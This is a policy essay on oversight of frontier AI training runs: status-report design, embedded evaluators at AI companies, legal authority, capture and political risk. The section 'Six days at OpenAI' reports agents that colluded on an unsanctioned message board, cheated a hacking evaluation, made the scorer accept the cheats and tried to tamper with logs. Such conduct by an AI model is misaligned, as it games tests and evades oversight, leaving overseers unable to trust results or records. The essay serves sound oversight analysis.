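Anthropic (2023) proposed that developers confidentially register large training runs with their home government before training starts. The entry would give the model's specifications, the computing infrastructure, the intended completion date and the safety plans. A recurring data item would also show how the run later departed from the plan, which a single registration would not.

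The invented example below follows DD Form 1423 but omits the blocks that identify the parties. It covers the same training run as before, which uses 100,000 chips for 60 days.

| Block | What it asks for | Entry for the training run |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Number; title; subtitle | A001; training run status report; pre-training |
| 4 | Data item description | A new one, with the four records described below |
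| 5 | Task that creates the data | Conditions attached to the approval at the pre-training review |
| 6 | Office that judges adequacy | The official's technical staff |
| 7 | Inspection and acceptance | At the company, after evaluators compare a sample with the original logs |
| 8 | Approval code | None for routine reports; A (approval needed) for any change that weakens a safeguard |
| 9 | Distribution statement | The recipients in Block 14 only |
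| 10 | Frequency | Every ten days, and after any trigger event |
| 11 | As-of date | Two days before submission |
| 12 | First submission | 30 days before the pre-training review, as the baseline |
| 13 | Later submissions | On schedule, or within 24 hours of a trigger event |
| 14, 15 | Recipients; copies | Official's office, embedded evaluators and the board's safety committee; one shared copy |
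| 16 | Remarks | Trigger events: a model reaches a network it should not; a monitor fails; compute exceeds the plan by 10 percent; the safety margin falls below 20 percent. No parameters, code or architecture |
| 17, 18 | Price group; estimated price | II; $12,000 a report |

The company would keep the single copy in a repository that the official's office controls, the compromise DoD's 2025 manual recommends for contractors' data. Assuming each report takes 80 hours of extra work at $150 an hour, six reports would cost $72,000. Renting the chips would cost about $360 million at the earlier price of $2.50 an hour.

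Block 8 gives the official some oversight. Most reports only describe what happened, so the official would have nothing to approve. But if engineers wanted to switch off a monitor because it slows the run, the official's staff would have to agree first, much as DoD controls changes to a technical baseline. The company could strengthen a safeguard at any time and report it afterward.

Companies already have much of the data that such deliverables would contain. Anthropic let METR review internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI has promised to give Apollo Research evaluation results and records from training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also lists safety case documents and transcripts of past training and evaluation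 runs.

| Record | What each report would contain | What would probably be new |
|---|---|---|
| Compute against plan | Operations used and planned to date; the company's total compute, by use | A plan fixed in advance; a total that has to add up |
| Evaluation results | Latest tests of saved copies; forecast for the finished model; share of tests the model recognized | The same tests on a fixed schedule, including abandoned ones |
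| Incident log | What happened, which model, which safeguards were active | A shared definition of an incident; a signed statement when there were none |
| Changes to safeguards | Each change to monitors, network settings or sandboxes, and who approved it | One log for all changes |

Compute is the easiest of the four to check, but it can mislead on its own. In the earlier example, compute could have been exactly on plan when tests sharply raised the forecast of the model's hacking skill. An official who saw only compute would make the same mistake as one who compared the radar's spending with its budget and ignored how much work the contractor had finished.

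The company-wide total helps the official detect unreported runs. Suppose a company owns 300,000 chips and its reports account for 250,000. At the speed assumed earlier, the other 50,000 could perform about $10^{26}$ operations in 60 days, which is enough to train a frontier model, so the official would ask what those chips were doing.

For the incident log, METR has listed what an outside investigator would need to learn, according to The Decoder. The first questions are which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning developed. Investigators would also ask whether the agent deceived people, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether particular reinforcement learning runs had encouraged the behavior. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. A 24-hour notice could therefore cover only the first few questions,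 and later reports would have to cover the rest.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the questions. California's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI, alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The allegation shows how much incident counts could differ if each company decided for itself what to log.

### How far the September pledges have gone

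On September 12 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training processes as well as finished models. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Of the two companies, Anthropic has gone further. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, announced employee-like access for a METR team. The team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR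 may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, needs the company's approval to publish its review of the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how fast the company's research is accelerating. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work began well before the pledge and was separate from it.

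OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and the nonprofit research lab Transluce as its four assessors on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will work at the company for four months, and Transluce will have six weeks starting in early December. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an inspector's.

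Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

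| Question | DCMA staff | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Mostly Congress | METR raises its own funds; Anthropic supplies computers and offices | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing and workspace |
| What may they see? | Work and records under the contract | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see, with three exclusions | Agreed models, runs and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
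| Whom do they tell? | The program office, senior officials, Congress | The public, after redactions | The public, after redactions; Transluce also gives the board's safety committee a full version |
| What can they demand? | Correction of a contract breach, backed by withheld payments | Nothing, though they can publish criticism | Nothing, though they can publish refusals and appeal to the committee |

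The evaluators may see more than DCMA in one respect, because they can ask whether a model is safe and not only whether it meets a contract. But they can only report a problem, such as a gap in OpenAI's monitoring of a training run, whereas a DCMA quality specialist who finds 12 missing test records can require the contractor to respond. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programs may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

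If the official in the scheme existed, evaluators could also send findings to that official. They might first ask the responsible team to fix the monitoring gap, then the head of safety. If neither did, the official could suspend the run. Evaluators could still publish their findings, a useful second route that DCMA's reports lack.

The assessors at OpenAI also depend on the company for access to its staff. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. When OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

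In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this, and no outsider can tell who is right. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to mention problems to assessors, and resident inspectors often first learn where to look from informal remarks.

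### Six days at OpenAI

The best evidence of what outsiders can find came before the pledges. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported the results on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

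OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from July 7 to 13, but the report covers events from June 26. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, shared an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they found a universal cheat for ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation they were taking. They then spent days working out how to make the scoring software accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

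Testing the finished model could not have revealed this, because it concerns what many copies did together during an internal evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses this case to argue that tests just before release come too late. The attempt to tamper with logs also matters for the data item, since an incident log is only as reliable as the records it is based on. Block 7 therefore has evaluators compare samples with the original logs, which the company should keep where no agent can alter them.

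Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. METR fared worse at Anthropic in the fall, when redactions removed most of its strongest evidence. However, OpenAI had invited the three researchers after a public disaster, when it had good reason to cooperate, so the case is little evidence of what a company would show in ordinary times.

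According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks in March attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In the October exercise at OpenAI, two people found the same kind of flaws in three weeks. Small teams can find important problems, but nobody knows how many these teams missed.

### Where a right of access could come from

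DCMA can enter a plant because the company agreed to it in a paid contract. The government could likewise require the status report in its contracts to buy AI. Officials know how to write such contracts, the company agrees to the terms in advance, and the government can withhold payment if a report is late or false. SpaceX gave the government a close look at Falcon 9 merely in the hope of winning its business.

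The argument against relying on purchases is that they cover too little. A company may finish pre-training a model months before an agency decides to buy it, so the contract would come too late to cover that training run. Agencies also tend to buy finished AI as a commercial item, which gives them little data. A company can also give up a government contract. Amodei counts his company's clash with the Department of War among the costly stands it has taken, according to thezvi.

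Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the basis of the 2023 reporting order, lets the president inspect records and premises as well as demand reports. It could in principle authorize resident staff even at a company that sells nothing to the government. A president could use it within weeks, which is its main advantage in an emergency. It also lets the president withhold a company's confidential information from publication.

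If a president used the Defense Production Act to require data deliverables and resident inspection at AI companies, the next president could revoke the order, as happened to the Biden administration's AI order in January 2025. Congress also has to renew the Act periodically. A company could argue in court that placing permanent inspectors at a software business goes beyond what Congress meant by administering the Act. Even if the government won, it could monitor a training run but would have no authority to stop it.

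A statute could provide that authority. It would bind every company above a threshold, including those that would never volunteer, and could fund the inspectors, protect the information they see and set penalties. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, several experts said that without standards and legislation, the companies could dictate how outsiders examine them.

There are two serious arguments against legislating now. The first is that Congress might pass something worse than the current patchwork. thezvi thought Anthropic's leaked draft was not clearly better than no law, given how much state law it would override. The second is that nobody yet knows what to require. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that talk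 of "auditing" is premature. Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, was writing in a personal capacity.

Congress could answer the second argument by putting only the right of access in the statute and leaving the contents of the status report to a regulator, who can revise them as methods improve. Most of the example item doesn't depend on settled methods, since an engineer can count operations and record a change to a network setting without a theory of how models come to deceive people. Stationing inspectors in an office without the owner's consent might still face a constitutional challenge, because US law limits searches of private businesses. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by giving the company a hearing before a judge when it objects.

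Every embedded evaluation today depends on the company's consent. This arrangement has given evaluators access within weeks to material that a cautious regulator might never have thought to request, and employees probably talk more freely to guests than to enforcers. But the company chooses the evaluators, sets the scope and can end the evaluation. As recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters. Within days, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have moved past that position. Anthropic said the account didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Publication rights that can change that much in three days are a weak basis for oversight.

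Voluntary agreement seems sufficient to try the status report at one or two companies this year. The trial would show what the report costs and whether anyone reads it. Only a statute would make an unwilling company deliver it.

### Stolen models and trade secrets

Each outsider with access to an AI company's data gives thieves another way to reach it. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers systematically probed its infrastructure and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but considered both attacks near misses.

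The best protection is to keep the material at each company. Evaluators at Anthropic work on the company's computers, and OpenAI's protocols call for a secure environment on site. The example status report contains no parameters, so stealing it wouldn't give anyone a model, but it would reveal a company's compute plans and how its models performed. A government office that held such reports from every developer would be a prime target for spies.

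Companies also worry that evaluators will pass secrets to rivals. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The bar on working at two laboratories seems reasonable, but if its staff watched the evaluators, the company would learn what they suspect.

The best evidence about risk can itself be a trade secret. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions of METR's study but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. The risk of helping rivals justifies withholding details from the public but not from a government official sworn to secrecy, who could read the full version and judge whether the public summary is fair.

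### Too few people who know what to look for

Anthropic has given independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks, and it compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He notes that large banks are examined by whole teams with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects six people who have to read everything and design their own tests to spend most of their time just keeping up.

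Hiring is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Placing 20 evaluators at each of the six companies in the White House accord, at $500,000 a year per evaluator, would cost $60 million a year, a sixth of the cost of renting chips for the example run. METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. But few people can do this work, and the companies they would inspect also want to hire them. A government agency on civil service pay would struggle to compete, and DCMA's experience suggests that an agency that loses its specialists needs years to replace them.

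A standard report helps somewhat, because evaluators who receive the same four records every ten days spend less time searching for them. The government could also license outside groups instead of hiring every inspector itself, which would put inspectors in place sooner but make their independence more important.

### Evaluators who share their hosts' outlook

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has.

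Capture is a real danger here, perhaps more than in defense plants, where the evidence for it is indirect and DCMA specialists and factory managers don't usually come from the same small professional community. METR's record offers some reassurance. It took no payment for its study of Anthropic, and while Amodei was calling for a slower pace, it reported that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before. It also questioned whether the models were still below the company's early warning threshold. But McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so the study doesn't show what METR would do in a sharp disagreement.

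Financial ties between evaluators and AI companies can be closer in other cases. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's protocols now include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. It would help more to have an official choose the evaluators and rotate them among companies, but companies want to keep people who know their secrets away from rivals. A gap of several months between assignments would be a workable compromise, though it would leave scarce experts idle or on other work.

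### Inspection as a political weapon

A government with inspectors in every AI company could use them against a company it dislikes. Officials might open an inspection after a chief executive criticized the president, leak an embarrassing incident log before a stock offering, or pass a company's plans to a competitor with better connections. Anthropic's clash with the Department of War shows that disputes between the government and AI companies happen. If that department did the inspecting, as it does for defense contractors through DCMA, a customer in a dispute with a company would also have inspectors in that company's offices.

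The objection is strongest against the Defense Production Act, under which the president decides what to demand, and weakest against voluntary agreements, because a company can withdraw if the inspections become hostile. A statute could limit the danger by placing the inspectors in an agency that doesn't buy AI and whose head the president can't dismiss at will, although the courts may not uphold the limit on dismissal. It could require the same report from every company on the same schedule, so that a special demand for one of them would stand out. It could also make leaks a crime and require a log of every time someone opens a file.

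If the attorney general of California could use every entry in OpenAI's incident log against it in court, the company's lawyers would want the log to be short. A law could bar penalties based on what a company reports promptly and penalize only what it leaves out. Some negligence would then go unpunished, but that is probably worth accepting for a log that engineers fill in honestly, as long as victims can still sue over the harm itself.
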